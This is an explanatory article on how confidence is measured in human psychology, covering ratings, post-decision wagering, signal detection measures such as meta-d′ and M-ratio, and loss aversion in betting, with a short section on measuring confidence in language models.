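# When measures of human confidence disagree, and what that implies for language models

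## What does it mean for two measures of confidence to disagree?

In psychology, confidence is a person's sense of how likely it is that a decision they have made is correct. It is part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Psychologists have studied it since the 1880s, mostly by asking people how sure they are, but they can also have people bet on their answers, time their responses, let them skip a question, or record their brain activity. These measures tend to agree roughly. When they disagree, it is unclear which, if any, gives the person's real confidence, or whether a person has a single real level of confidence at all.

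A first-order decision is a judgment about the world, such as which of two lines is longer, and a second-order judgment is about that decision, such as whether it is probably right. Dienes, in *Subjective measures of unconscious knowledge*, applies the same distinction to mental states. The distinction matters because a person's confidence may not match the information they have. They may have good information about the lines without knowing that they have it, or feel sure with little evidence.

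### The measures

A confidence rating is a person's explicit report, on a scale, of how sure they are of being correct. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) reproduces the scale that Peirce and Jastrow used in the nineteenth century, which ran from 0, for no preference between the two answers, to 3, for as much confidence as one could have about such faint sensations. Modern scales may offer only "guess" and "sure", or allow any percentage. The Perceptual Awareness Scale looks similar, but people use its four steps to rate how clearly they saw a stimulus, not how likely they are to be right.

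In post-decision wagering, a person bets money or tokens on a decision they have already made, and the experimenter uses the size of the stake as a measure of their confidence. Fleming and Dolan explain that researchers use wagers because people have little incentive to rate their confidence truthfully, and because animals can't understand instructions about confidence.

Other measures are implicit, meaning the subject does not report confidence. Response time is the simplest. In many models of decision-making, the brain sums noisy evidence until the total reaches a bound, so weak evidence takes longer and a slow answer suggests low confidence. An opt-out lets the subject decline a trial. Dolphins, pigeons and monkeys all use opt-outs to earn more when a decision is uncertain. But a subject who opts out gives no answer, so researchers cannot check whether the doubt was justified on that trial,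 as Fleming and Dolan point out. Researchers also look for brain signals that vary with how certain a decision is, including the firing of single neurons and electrical activity at the scalp.

### One trial, three readings

In an invented trial, a line flashes on a screen, and a woman has to say whether it was longer or shorter than a reference line. She presses "longer" after 1.9 seconds, though she usually takes 0.8. Asked how sure she is, she says 80%. She can then bet £1 or £2 on her answer, winning that amount if she is right and losing it if she is wrong. She bets £1. Her rating suggests that she was fairly confident, but her slow answer and small bet suggest that she was not.

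The disagreement may be noise. On this reading, she has one inner estimate of her chances, say 70%, and each measure reflects it with some random error. The rating happened to come out high and the bet low, and a lapse of attention delayed the key press. Over many trials, the mismatches should then go in both directions, without any pattern.

Or she has one estimate, and each measure distorts it differently. Her low bet is odd because, as Dienes and Seth (2009) observe in *Gambling on the unconscious*, anyone who wants to maximize expected winnings should take the higher stake whenever they have any confidence at all. At 80%, a £2 stake has an expected gain of £1.20 and a £1 stake only 60p. Dislike of losing could explain her choice, but if her confidence really is 80%, she must weigh a lost pound more than four times as heavily as a pound won. If she says "80%" when her confidence is nearer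 60%, she need only weigh it a little over one and a half times as heavily. According to Dienes, such distortions can enter either between the first-order state and the person's thought about it, or between that thought and the answer the experimenter's scale allows.

The remaining possibility is that the measures reflect two different states. Her response time depends on the evidence that had built up when she pressed the key, and her rating came later. Fleming and Dolan describe a model by Pleskac and Busemeyer in which evidence keeps accumulating after the choice, so she could have been unsure when she pressed the key and 80% sure a moment later. In other models, the evidence for the choice and the evidence for the report build up separately. But people also seem to use the speed of their own decisions as a cue to how confident they should be, so rating and response time may agree only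 because response time influences the rating.

Deciding between these readings requires a pattern over many trials, and some patterns are stronger evidence than others.

### Three kinds of disagreement

Measures can disagree in average level. Dienes and Seth had 70 students memorize strings of letters generated by hidden rules, then judge whether new strings followed the same rules. After each judgment, one group bet one or two sweets on it and the other group said "guess" or "sure". The groups were about equally accurate, at 65% and 67%, but the bettors bet only one sweet on 63% of trials, while the raters said "guess" on 46%. A steady bias, such as reluctance to lose sweets, can alone produce a gap like that. Comparing levels also requires a common scale, which often does not exist, as when one measure is in seconds and the other is a percentage.

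Two measures can also differ in how they rank a person's decisions from least to most sure. Comparing rankings does not require a common scale. Dienes describes an experiment by Riccardo Pedersini that recorded skin conductance, a measure of sweating, while people judged letter strings for reward or punishment. Conductance was higher before wrong choices than before right ones, even among trials that people reported as guesses. A steady bias does not explain this so easily, because it leaves the order of trials intact. A timid bettor, for example, still bets most on the surest answers. But noise does change the order, so two poor measures of a single state will correlate weakly. A category as coarse as "guess" may also hide differences that the person did notice.

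Finally, a manipulation may move one measure and not the other, or move them in opposite directions. Psychologists call this a dissociation, though they use the word for other mismatches between measures as well. In *‘Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is!’*, people guessed which of two colors would come up next. Their betting changed with losing streaks, while confidence ratings did not vary with the length of a streak. (The bets and the ratings came from separate experiments with different payoffs, which weakens the comparison.)

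A response to a manipulation is stronger evidence than a gap in level or a weak correlation because noise and fixed bias are less likely to explain it. Averaging over many trials removes most of the noise. A fixed bias is present with and without the manipulation, so it cannot by itself create a difference between the two conditions.

When two measures of confidence move in opposite directions, that is close to proof that no single inner quantity drives both. Suppose one quantity *s* drives both the rating, *f*(*s*), and the bet, *g*(*s*), and neither falls when *s* rises. If a manipulation raises the ratings, *s* must have risen, because otherwise *f*(*s*) could not have. The bets then cannot have fallen, so if they did, one quantity is not driving both measures. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, prove the general result and call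 the pattern a double dissociation.

The clearest cases come from vision. Schmidt (2008), in *Measuring unconscious cognition*, describes experiments in which one arrow flashes just before another that masks it. As the interval between them lengthens, the first arrow increasingly affects how fast people respond to the second. Yet with some timings, people get worse at saying which way the first arrow pointed over part of the same range of intervals.

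The result is weaker when one measure changes and the other does not. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, compare the unchanged measure to an old barometer with a sticking needle, which may not move if the pressure changes only slightly. Confidence could likewise fall slightly during a losing streak without showing up on a coarse rating scale. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* states more generally that finding a factor that affects one task and not another is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring two underlying variables.

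Even when two measures move in opposite directions, they may not reflect two kinds of confidence. The proof assumes that the manipulation changes *s* but not *f* or *g*, whereas a losing streak might change how people bet without changing how sure they are. The measures would then reflect different things, but one of those things would be an appetite for risk, not a second kind of confidence. For the same reason, both measures have to concern the same decision. If one measures confidence about the line and the other measures confidence about the whole session, a mismatch between them means very little.

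### Calibration and metacognitive sensitivity

Measures of confidence can also differ in how well they match the facts, which can be judged separately by calibration and by metacognitive sensitivity. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. A person who is right on three quarters of the answers they say they are 75% sure of is well calibrated at that level. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a confidence measure separates the person's own correct answers from their errors.

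Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine someone who gets 60% of a quiz right and rates every correct answer 90% and every error 80%. Her calibration is bad because her average rating is 86%, which is 26 points too high. Her sensitivity is perfect in one respect, since anyone who knew her habits could use her ratings to tell all her right answers from her wrong ones. A man who also gets 60% right but rates every answer 60% is perfectly calibrated, though his ratings are useless for telling which answers to trust. He does slightly better than she does on the Brier score, a common overall measure that averages the squared gap between rating and outcome, with 0.24 against her 0.26 (lower is better).

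Calling one measure of confidence better than another makes sense only if we say what it is better at. Bets in pounds and response times in seconds have no calibration until someone converts them into probabilities, but either can have good sensitivity. Calibration also depends heavily on metacognitive bias, a person's general tendency to report high or low confidence whatever their accuracy. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* quotes an early remark that some observers are nearly always confident and others seldom are. Sensitivity tends to rise as the task gets easier, so researchers correct for this with statistics such as meta-d′, the first-order sensitivity an ideal observer would need to produce the same ratings.

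### The guessing and zero-correlation criteria

Psychologists have been most interested in the disagreement between what people can do and what they think they can do. Two tests for it treat accuracy as evidence that people know something, and confidence as evidence that they know they know it. Dienes and Seth trace both tests to a 1995 paper by Dienes and others.

A person meets the guessing criterion for unconscious knowledge if their accuracy is above chance on the trials where they say they are guessing. They meet the zero-correlation criterion if their confidence is unrelated to their accuracy. Suppose someone makes 200 two-way choices, calls 80 of them guesses, and gets 52 of those right. Her accuracy on the guesses is 65%, above the 50% expected by chance, so she meets the guessing criterion. If she is also right on 65% of the 120 choices she feels sure about, she meets the zero-correlation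 criterion as well. If she is right on 80% of those, she does not, and the natural conclusion is that she has both conscious and unconscious knowledge, a mixture Dienes calls typical.

*Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024) describes how Peirce and Jastrow tested themselves by comparing slightly different pressures on a finger, and did better than chance even when they rated their preference at zero. The mismatch is more extreme in blindsight, where people with damage to the primary visual cortex can discriminate stimuli they deny seeing.

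The obvious objection to the guessing criterion is that a cautious person might say "guess" whenever she lacks real conviction. The above-chance accuracy could then come entirely from answers in which she had a little confidence. Schmidt and colleagues make a related objection to studies that select the trials with the lowest visibility ratings. They argue that a low rating reflects the person's criterion, the amount of evidence they require before giving a higher one, and does not show that the stimulus was hard to discriminate. They are writing about visibility, but the guessing criterion selects trials in much the same way.

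Dienes replies with an experiment in which people judged letter strings while producing random digits. The extra task reduced their accuracy on answers they had some confidence in, but not on answers they called guesses. It is hard to see why mere caution in using the word "guess" would protect an answer from distraction. This is decent evidence that guesses are different, but a later experiment that Dienes reports complicates it. In that experiment, distraction spared both pure guesses and answers that people attributed to intuition, even though they had confidence in the intuitive answers.

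The zero-correlation criterion handles caution better, because a real relation between confidence and accuracy remains when a person moves the line between "guess" and "sure". But a person whose conscious and unconscious knowledge were equally accurate would also show no correlation. Fleming and Lau add that someone who vividly hallucinates a target will be confident and wrong, which lowers the correlation even though the experience was conscious.

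### The same question for language models

Researchers also measure confidence in language models, mainly in four ways. Verbalized confidence is what the model states in words or numbers when asked how sure it is. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the text of an answer. Sampling agreement is the share of its repeated answers to one question that agree in meaning. A probe is a simple classifier trained to estimate a quantity, such as likely correctness, from the model's internal activations. These measures can also disagree. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* and found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and token probability on individual questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that both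 imperfectly reflect one richer internal state. But if a model states 95% confidence and its token probability is 60%, the gap could also be noise, a habit of confident phrasing picked up in training, or a sign that the two numbers measure different things.

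## How can we tell how well confidence tracks accuracy?

Metacognitive sensitivity, or how well confidence tracks accuracy, is hard to measure because most of the obvious scores also change with task difficulty and with how readily the person gives high confidence ratings. Researchers mostly handle this with signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people choose between two answers when their evidence is noisy.

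### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose a woman sees a series of lines and has to call each one long or short. The theory treats her evidence on each trial as a single number, with higher numbers favoring "long". Perception is noisy, so the same line gives a slightly different number every time. Over many trials, the numbers for long lines form a bell-shaped, or Gaussian, curve, and the numbers for short lines form another centered on a lower number. Because the curves overlap, she will make some mistakes however hard she tries.

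Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. Her criterion is the value above which she answers "long". To estimate both, researchers need only her hit rate, which is the share of long lines she calls long, and her false-alarm rate, which is the share of short lines she calls long. Maniscalco and Lau (2014), in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, give the formulas:

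d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the center of a standard Gaussian curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

If she calls 84% of the long lines long and 16% of the short ones, her d′ is about 2 and her criterion is 0, midway between the curves. If the experimenter then fines her for wrongly saying "long", she might say it for only 69% of the long lines and 7% of the short ones. Her accuracy falls from 84% to 81%, but her d′ is still about 2 because she sees the lines as well as before and has only moved her criterion, to about 0.5.

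### Confidence as a second detection task

The same approach works for confidence, except that the woman now has to tell her own right answers from her wrong ones. A hit is high confidence after a correct answer, and a false alarm is high confidence after an error. Researchers call these type-2 hits and false alarms, and the ones about the lines type-1.

Say she gives 200 answers in another, harder session, and rates her confidence in each as high or low:

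| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98 | 42 | 140 |
| Error | 24 | 36 | 60 |

Her type-2 hit rate is 98/140, or 0.70, and her type-2 false-alarm rate is 24/60, or 0.40. These rates give one point on a graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate. Straight lines from that point to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) make a crude type-2 curve, and the area under it is (1 + 0.70 − 0.40)/2, or 0.65. If you pick one of her correct answers and one of her errors at random, and guess that the one with higher confidence is correct, tossing a coin when the ratings are equal, you will be right 65% of the time. An area of 0.5 would mean that her ratings are useless for this purpose, and an area of 1 would mean that they are perfect.

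A confidence scale with more levels gives more points and a smoother curve. With four levels, researchers first count every rating above 1 as high, then every rating above 2, then only ratings of 4, and plot the two rates as a point each time.

The usual formula for d′ would give 0.78 for 0.70 and 0.40, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes two Gaussian curves. The curves for the evidence behind correct and incorrect answers aren't Gaussian. She says "long" only when her evidence is above the criterion, so the curves for her "long" answers, right or wrong, are cut off at that point.

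### Why the area rises when the task gets easier

The simplest model of confidence uses the evidence that produced the answer. The woman has two further criteria, one on each side of the first, and reports high confidence when her evidence lies beyond the outer ones. Maniscalco and Lau work through a case with a d′ of 2, a main criterion of 0 and confidence criteria at −1 and +1. It gives a type-2 hit rate of 0.59 and a false-alarm rate of 0.14. If we keep all the criteria where they are and change only d′, we get:

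| d′ | Answers correct | Type-2 hit rate | Type-2 false-alarm rate | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

The area rises even though she produces her ratings in the same way throughout. When the curves are far apart, a short line can push her evidence only slightly past the criterion, so her errors come with weak evidence and low confidence, while her correct answers come with stronger evidence than before. Fleming and Lau point out that, at the other extreme, someone who cannot tell the lines apart at all is right only by luck, so nothing in her evidence could distinguish her correct answers from her errors.

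A higher type-2 area therefore doesn't show that one person has better insight than another, or that people have better insight into their eyesight than into their memory, because the difference may come from the first-order task. One solution is to adjust the difficulty for each person until everyone is equally accurate. People's type-2 areas still differ when researchers do this. Fleming and Dolan describe an experiment with two visual tasks, one about orientation and one about contrast. People with a high area on one task tended to have a high area on the other, although their performance on one did not predict their performance on the other.

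Another weakness of the area from a single point is that it depends on how cautious the person is. In the case with a d′ of 2, suppose the woman becomes more cautious and moves her confidence criteria out to −2 and +2. Her evidence is unchanged, but the area drops from 0.73 to 0.59. In theory, the area under a full curve should not depend on caution in this way.

### Fitting meta-d′

Matching difficulty is often impractical, so Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed a statistical correction. In the simple model, d′ and the criterion determine the whole type-2 curve for each answer. It is therefore possible to work backwards from a person's ratings to meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce them. The procedure requires only answers and ratings, so researchers can use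 it for language models too. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the person's actual d′ and criterion from her answers.
2. Count how often she gave each confidence rating to long lines she called long, long lines she called short, and so on. A four-point scale gives 16 counts.
3. Pick a trial value for meta-d′ and imagine an ideal observer with that sensitivity. Give this observer the same bias as the person, by keeping the ratio of criterion to d′ the same, and choose some confidence criteria, three on each side for a four-point scale.
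4. Work out how often the ideal observer would give each rating to each kind of answer. For long lines called long, for example, this is the area of the long-line curve between two neighboring confidence criteria, divided by its whole area above the main criterion.
5. Adjust meta-d′ and the confidence criteria until the person's actual counts are as probable as possible.

The division in the fourth step makes the fit depend on how she rated each kind of answer, not on how many of each kind she gave. Meta-d′ and d′ therefore come from different aspects of her behavior but have the same units. M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, and researchers often call it metacognitive efficiency.

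Suppose that half the lines behind the 200 answers above were long and that the woman did equally well on both kinds. Her d′ is then about 1.05. An ideal observer with that d′ who was highly confident in 70% of correct answers would also be highly confident in about 47% of errors, or 28 out of 60. The woman was highly confident in only 24. The ideal observer would need a d′ of about 1.34 to match her. That is her meta-d′, so her M-ratio is about 1.27.

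This depends on very few trials. If she had been confident in 28 of her errors, her M-ratio would have been about 1, and with 32, about 0.76. Chance alone could easily change the count by four from one session to the next.

### What values below and above 1 suggest

An M-ratio of 1 means that her ratings separate right from wrong answers as well as the evidence behind those answers allows. A value below 1 suggests that some of this evidence was lost or corrupted before the rating. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ten million trials with a d′ of 2, adding noise to the evidence for the rating but not to the evidence for the answer. The noise had the same standard deviation as the original curves, and meta-d′ fell to 1.07, an M-ratio of about 0.54. But Fleming and Lau note that a person whose confidence criteria drift from trial to trial will also have a low meta-d′, even if she loses none of the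 evidence, so the cause cannot be identified from a low M-ratio alone.

An M-ratio above 1 suggests that when she gave the rating, she had information she had not used in her answer. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, mentions hunches and further processing of the stimulus as possible sources. Another possible explanation is that the researcher pooled easy and hard trials. This raises M-ratio artificially, because people can give high ratings to the easy trials and low ratings to the hard ones.

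M-ratio is easy to interpret only if its assumptions hold. The task must have two possible answers. The evidence must form two Gaussian curves of equal width, and the answer and the confidence rating must draw on the same evidence. The person must keep the same criteria throughout the task.

The Gaussian assumption can strongly affect M-ratio. Dayan (2023), in *Metacognitive Information Theory*, discusses an extreme case in which a person either knows the answer for certain or guesses blindly. To be right 84% of the time, she would need to know 68% of the answers and guess half of the other 32% correctly. If she gives high ratings to what she knows and low ratings to her guesses, she will never be confident and wrong. Her M-ratio will be far above 1, although she has used no extra information. Answering some quiz questions is probably closer to this case than to judging the length of a line.

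Researchers assume the two curves have equal widths partly for convenience. Unequal widths can make a person seem to have better insight into one answer than the other, and confidence ratings alone cannot distinguish this from a real difference in insight. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal widths unless researchers can estimate the widths without using the ratings, for example by changing the payoffs for each answer.

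The assumption of shared evidence matters most for disagreements between measures. In *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, Mamassian and de Gardelle (2025) drop this assumption and estimate two quantities. Confidence noise is noise that affects only the rating. Confidence boost is the weight given in the rating to information that did not go into the answer, from 0 for none to 1 for complete access to the stimulus. The two can offset each other, so an observer with a noise of 0.5 and a boost of 0.2 can produce the same type-2 hit and false-alarm rates as one with a noise of 1.39 and a boost of 1. An M-ratio near 1 could therefore belong to someone who rates her confidence using exactly the evidence behind her answers, or to someone who has lost some of that evidence to noise but gained other information. To distinguish these cases, researchers need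 more than two levels of confidence or more than two stimulus strengths.

Maniscalco and Lau accept that meta-d′ is "descriptive but not explanatory". It summarizes how well a person's confidence ratings tracked their accuracy, compared with an ideal observer's, but doesn't explain how the person arrived at those ratings.

### How the measures perform on real data

Until recently, researchers had mostly assumed that M-ratio worked as intended. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested it and 16 other measures on six existing datasets, all from perceptual tasks with two possible answers. He first checked whether the measures fell when confidence tracked accuracy less well. In a few trials, he lowered the confidence rating by one point if the answer was correct and raised it by one point if it was wrong. Every measure fell. In one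 dataset, altering 2% of trials reduced the average meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and altering 6% reduced it to 0.72.

He then compared easy and hard versions of the same task using Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. Making the task easier had an effect of 2.47 on meta-d′. The effect on M-ratio was −0.18, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ leaves only a small effect in the opposite direction. Some researchers subtract d′ from meta-d′ instead, which overcorrects more, with an effect of −0.58.

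Metacognitive bias was a smaller problem, but it still affected the measures. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, the area under the type-2 curve rose by 0.51 standard deviations and M-ratio by 0.27. In theory, this bias should not affect the area, so real ratings evidently do not fit the theory exactly.

The results on reliability are less reassuring. Rahnev calculated each measure separately from odd and even trials and correlated the two sets of scores across people. The average correlation over all 17 measures was 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. He recommends at least 100 trials per person. Matthias Guggenmos had earlier found a correlation of only about 0.7 for M-ratio, even with 400 to 600 trials. Rahnev attributes the difference to the mixture of conditions in the datasets Guggenmos used.

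Scores from different days agreed much less well. The test-retest reliability of M-ratio was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. Average confidence had a reliability above 0.86 regardless of the number of trials. People seem to have stable habits in how high they rate their confidence, while their measured efficiency varies a lot from day to day. It is unclear how much of this variation is real change in the person. The result comes from one dataset of 70 people, though Rahnev cites a smaller study with similar findings.

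Low reliability matters most for studies that compare people, such as those that look for a link between M-ratio and brain structure. It matters less when researchers compare two conditions, or two measures of confidence, in the same people. This is because reliability depends partly on how much people differ from one another, and a comparison within each person does not depend on those differences.

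### Alternatives to M-ratio

Some researchers prefer to start from an explicit model of how confidence goes wrong. In one such model, people compare their evidence with confidence criteria that vary randomly from trial to trial. The amount of variation, called meta-noise, measures how poor their metacognition is. In another, people are unsure how noisy their evidence is, and the measure is the size of that doubt, called meta-uncertainty. Rahnev found that difficulty had only weak effects on either measure. Researchers can also fit these models to several difficulty levels at once, which is not possible with M-ratio.

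The two model-based measures rank people in largely unrelated orders, with correlations of 0.15, 0.03 and 0.06 in the three datasets Rahnev used for this comparison. If both were good measures of a single metacognitive ability, the orders should be roughly the same. Part of the reason may be that meta-uncertainty was much less precise than the other measures, but the two models may also detect different weaknesses. Rahnev thinks model-based measures should eventually replace M-ratio, but for now he recommends M-ratio as the default, with one of the other measures as a check.

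Dayan instead assumes as little as possible about how people produce their ratings. His measure, meta-𝓘, is the mutual information between confidence and accuracy, or how much a person's rating reduces our uncertainty about whether she is right. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In the example of 200 answers, 70% are correct, which leaves 0.881 bits of uncertainty about any one answer. The uncertainty is 0.715 bits for the 122 answers with high confidence, of which 80% are correct, and 0.996 bits for the 78 with low confidence, of which 54% are correct. The weighted average is 0.825 bits, so her ratings provide about 0.057 bits of information (calculated before rounding).

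Dayan suggests two ways to turn this into a measure of efficiency. One is to divide it by the total uncertainty, which gives 6% here. The other is to divide it by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would provide. For the woman's d′ of 1.05, that is about 0.056 bits, so her efficiency is almost exactly 1, whereas her M-ratio was 1.27. These two values differ mainly because Dayan's ideal observer can grade confidence with unlimited precision, while the woman could only choose "high" or "low". Dayan notes that one could instead limit the ideal observer to the same number of levels. Without such an adjustment, a person can get a better score merely because the experimenter gave her a longer scale.

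Meta-𝓘 also does not depend on what the ratings mean. If the woman misread the instructions and pressed "high" when unsure and "low" when sure, her meta-𝓘 would not change, because her ratings would be just as useful to anyone who knew she had reversed them. Her meta-d′ would change, because it depends on the order of the ratings.

### Ranking measures by how well they track accuracy

When two measures of confidence concern the same decisions, the area under the type-2 curve is enough to show which one tracks accuracy better. Because d′ is the same for both measures, it cannot explain a difference between them. The area depends only on how each measure ranks the trials, so the measures do not need a common scale.

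A fair comparison also has to account for how many levels each measure has. A choice between two stakes gives one point on the curve, while a percentage scale gives many. With only one point, the area under the curve can be low merely because of where the person draws the line between the stakes. Someone who hates losing money, for instance, will seldom choose the higher one. Splitting the percentage ratings into two levels, with the same share of trials in the upper level as received the higher stake, removes most of the percentage scale's advantage.

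Suppose a fair comparison gives an area of 0.75 for the woman's response times and 0.65 for her ratings. Her response times are then a better guide than her ratings to which of her answers to trust. This does not show that she felt unsure whenever she was slow. She may not have noticed that she was slow, or may not have taken it as a sign of anything. Fleming and Lau point out that researchers score metacognitive sensitivity by whether the answer was correct, not by the person's experience, which they cannot observe.

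A measure that faithfully reflects a person's confidence can still track her accuracy badly, because her beliefs about herself can be badly informed. Defining her real confidence as whatever best tracks her accuracy would therefore be a poor way to avoid this problem. Under that definition, nobody could have a poor opinion of her own good answers if her reaction times or brain activity revealed that they were good. Researchers study metacognition partly because some people do have such opinions.

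How well a person's confidence ratings track her accuracy still has some bearing on whether they reflect what she believes. If the ratings are unrelated to whether she is right, she may be giving them at random. Fleming and Lau argue that we need some evidence of sensitivity before we take high confidence to mean that she recognizes she did well. Beyond that minimum, a measure with a larger area under the curve is a better guide to whether her answers are right, but not necessarily to whether she believes they are.

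## Does betting reveal confidence better than asking?

Post-decision wagering attracted wide attention in 2007, when Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey presented it as an objective measure of awareness. They reasoned that people who know they are right will bet on it, so someone who keeps turning down a profitable bet probably doesn't know they are right.

Persaud (2009), in *Post-decision wagering*, gives two reasons for preferring bets to questions. First, money gives people a reason to reveal what they know, even if they would otherwise be too embarrassed to risk being wrong. Second, people understand questions differently, so one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6, but to bet they only need to understand how to place the bet. Persaud also points out that how researchers ask can change the answer. In 1911, Édouard Claparède described using a hidden pin to prick a woman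 who had amnesia. Afterward, she pulled her hand away whenever she saw him. She denied remembering the pinprick, but when he kept asking why she pulled away, she eventually said that some people might be hiding pins.

### Three tasks with bets

*Betting on Consciousness*, by Dobbs, Koch and Preuschoff, describes the 2007 experiments, in which people made a decision and then bet a small or large amount on it. In the first, GY, a man with blindsight, had to say whether a faint pattern was present where he reported seeing nothing. He was right on 70% of trials but bet high on only 48% of his correct answers. According to Scientific American's *Put Your Money Where Your Mind Is*, he bet high about half the time overall, almost at random. If the stakes were 1 and 2, betting like this would earn him about 0.6 per trial, while always betting high would earn 0.8. When GY could see the stimulus, he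 bet high much as other people would.

In the second experiment, people learned letter strings that followed a hidden rule and then judged new strings. They were right 81% of the time, but they bet high after only 45% of their correct answers and 32% of their errors. They were therefore right on about 86% of their high bets and 78% of their low ones. The second figure is very high for guessing, if a low bet means that people thought they were guessing.

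The third experiment used the Iowa gambling task, in which people draw cards from four decks. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it. People learned to prefer the good decks, but they usually turned over at least 30 cards from them before they began to bet boldly. In another version, the researchers stopped every ten trials to ask people what they knew about the game, and the delay disappeared. Persaud takes this as evidence that questions can change the state they are supposed to measure. He thinks it explains why earlier researchers, who had asked different kinds of questions, disagreed about whether people in this task know what they are doing.

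### Why would anyone bet low?

Anil Seth objected that no behavior can measure awareness directly, because conscious experience is subjective. He argued that a wager measures metacognition, since it depends on a judgment about whether the decision was right. Persaud and his colleagues replied in *Commentary to Note by Seth* (2008) that experiments show what wagering measures. They had also argued that choosing between two bets is much like choosing between "yes" and "no", so if GY could answer well but bet only at random, betting must require something extra. But that could simply be confidence. Seth's objection counts more against wagers as a measure of experience than as a measure of confidence.

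The payoffs are a bigger problem for both uses. The higher stake is the better bet at any confidence above 50%, so someone who only wants to maximize their expected winnings should bet high whether they are 55% or 95% sure. Their bets would then be unrelated to their accuracy, and the area under their type-2 curve would be 0.5, however well they could tell their correct answers from their wrong ones. Bets can reveal degrees of confidence only because people don't simply maximize their expected winnings.

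Dienes and Seth cite an experiment in which people could bet one, two or three tokens. People were more accurate when they bet two than when they bet one, although anyone confident enough to prefer two tokens to one should have bet three to maximize their expected winnings.

Aaron Schurger and Shlomi Sher suggested that people bet low because of loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to a loss than to a gain of the same size. Expected winnings can't explain a low bet by someone who thinks she has a 50% chance of being right, because both stakes then have an expected value of zero. If Schurger and Sher are right, someone who bets low may be fairly sure of her answer but hate losing money.

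Colin Clifford and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GY using a signal detection model in which the same sensory evidence determined both the visual decision and the bet. The model could reproduce his results. Persaud replies that wagering doesn't require the two decisions to use different evidence. If GY used the same evidence for both, he still used it successfully for the visual decision but not for the bet, which Persaud finds hard to explain without a lack of awareness. However, loss aversion is a fairly ordinary explanation for at least some of the missed profit.

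### How loss aversion affects a bet

Suppose a woman is right with probability *p* and gives each pound she loses λ times as much weight as each pound she wins. A stake of *S* pounds is then worth this much to her:

*S* × [*p* − λ(1 − *p*)]

The part in brackets is positive only if *p* is greater than λ/(1 + λ). Above that point, a higher stake is better. Below it, she would prefer not to bet, but she has to, so she chooses the lower stake.

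Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, estimated that people weighted losses 2.74 times as heavily as gains on average. With that weight, a high bet is worthwhile only above 2.74/3.74, or about 73% confidence. If the woman is 70% sure, a £2 bet is worth £1.40 minus 2.74 × 60p, or about −24p, and a £1 bet is worth about −12p. She will bet low even though she knows she is far from guessing. Individual estimates ranged from 1.94 to 4.53, which would put the cutoff between 66% and 82%, so two people who are both 75% sure could bet differently.

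Persaud accepts that people value money differently, and suggests comparing each person with themselves. GY's high bets on stimuli he could see provide such a comparison. But a loss-averse man who knows he is 95% likely to be right about stimuli he sees and 70% likely to be right about those he doesn't will still bet high on the first and low on the second. The comparison is convincing only if his accuracy is about the same in both conditions.

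In the simple formula above, the cutoff doesn't depend on the size of the stake. In Fleming and Dolan's model it does, because they assume that each extra pound matters less as the amount grows, and that this happens faster for gains than for losses. A £10 prize is then worth less than ten times as much as a £1 prize, while a £10 loss feels closer to ten times as bad as a £1 loss. They calculate the value of a gain by raising the amount to a power, and how bad a loss feels by raising the amount to a larger power and multiplying by the loss weight. With invented powers of 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses, and a loss weight of 2.74, someone would need to be 75% sure to bet £1 rather than 50p, and 78% sure to bet £10 rather than 50p.

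To test the model, they briefly showed 13 people a string of letters, followed by a mask, and asked whether it was a word. Each string appeared for one of three durations, so some were much harder to read than others. People then bet either 50p or a higher stake, which was £1, £2, £5 or £10 depending on the block. They won or lost real money on only one randomly chosen trial per block.

As the high stake rose, people chose it less often after correct answers, even when the words were easiest to see. Their d′ for the words stayed the same. They had mainly become more cautious about betting, which shifted their wagering criterion. Persaud and his colleagues took GY's 48% as evidence that he was unaware, because it was no better than chance. Fleming and Dolan point out that an experimenter could raise or lower such a figure just by changing the stakes.

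For the faintest strings, bets also separated correct answers from errors less well when the stake was larger. If only caution had changed, researchers could still have relied on this separation. Wagering sensitivity, a d′ calculated from high bets after correct answers and errors, fell from 0.91 with a £1 stake to 0.50 with a £10 stake. The usual formula for d′ isn't strictly valid for second-order judgments, so greater caution could in principle distort the result. Fleming and Dolan reply that, in their model, greater caution should have slightly raised wagering sensitivity. They also found more bad bets with the £10 stake (45%) than with the £1 stake (34%), but this is weaker support, because they count a low bet on a correct answer as a bad bet and cautious people make more of those.

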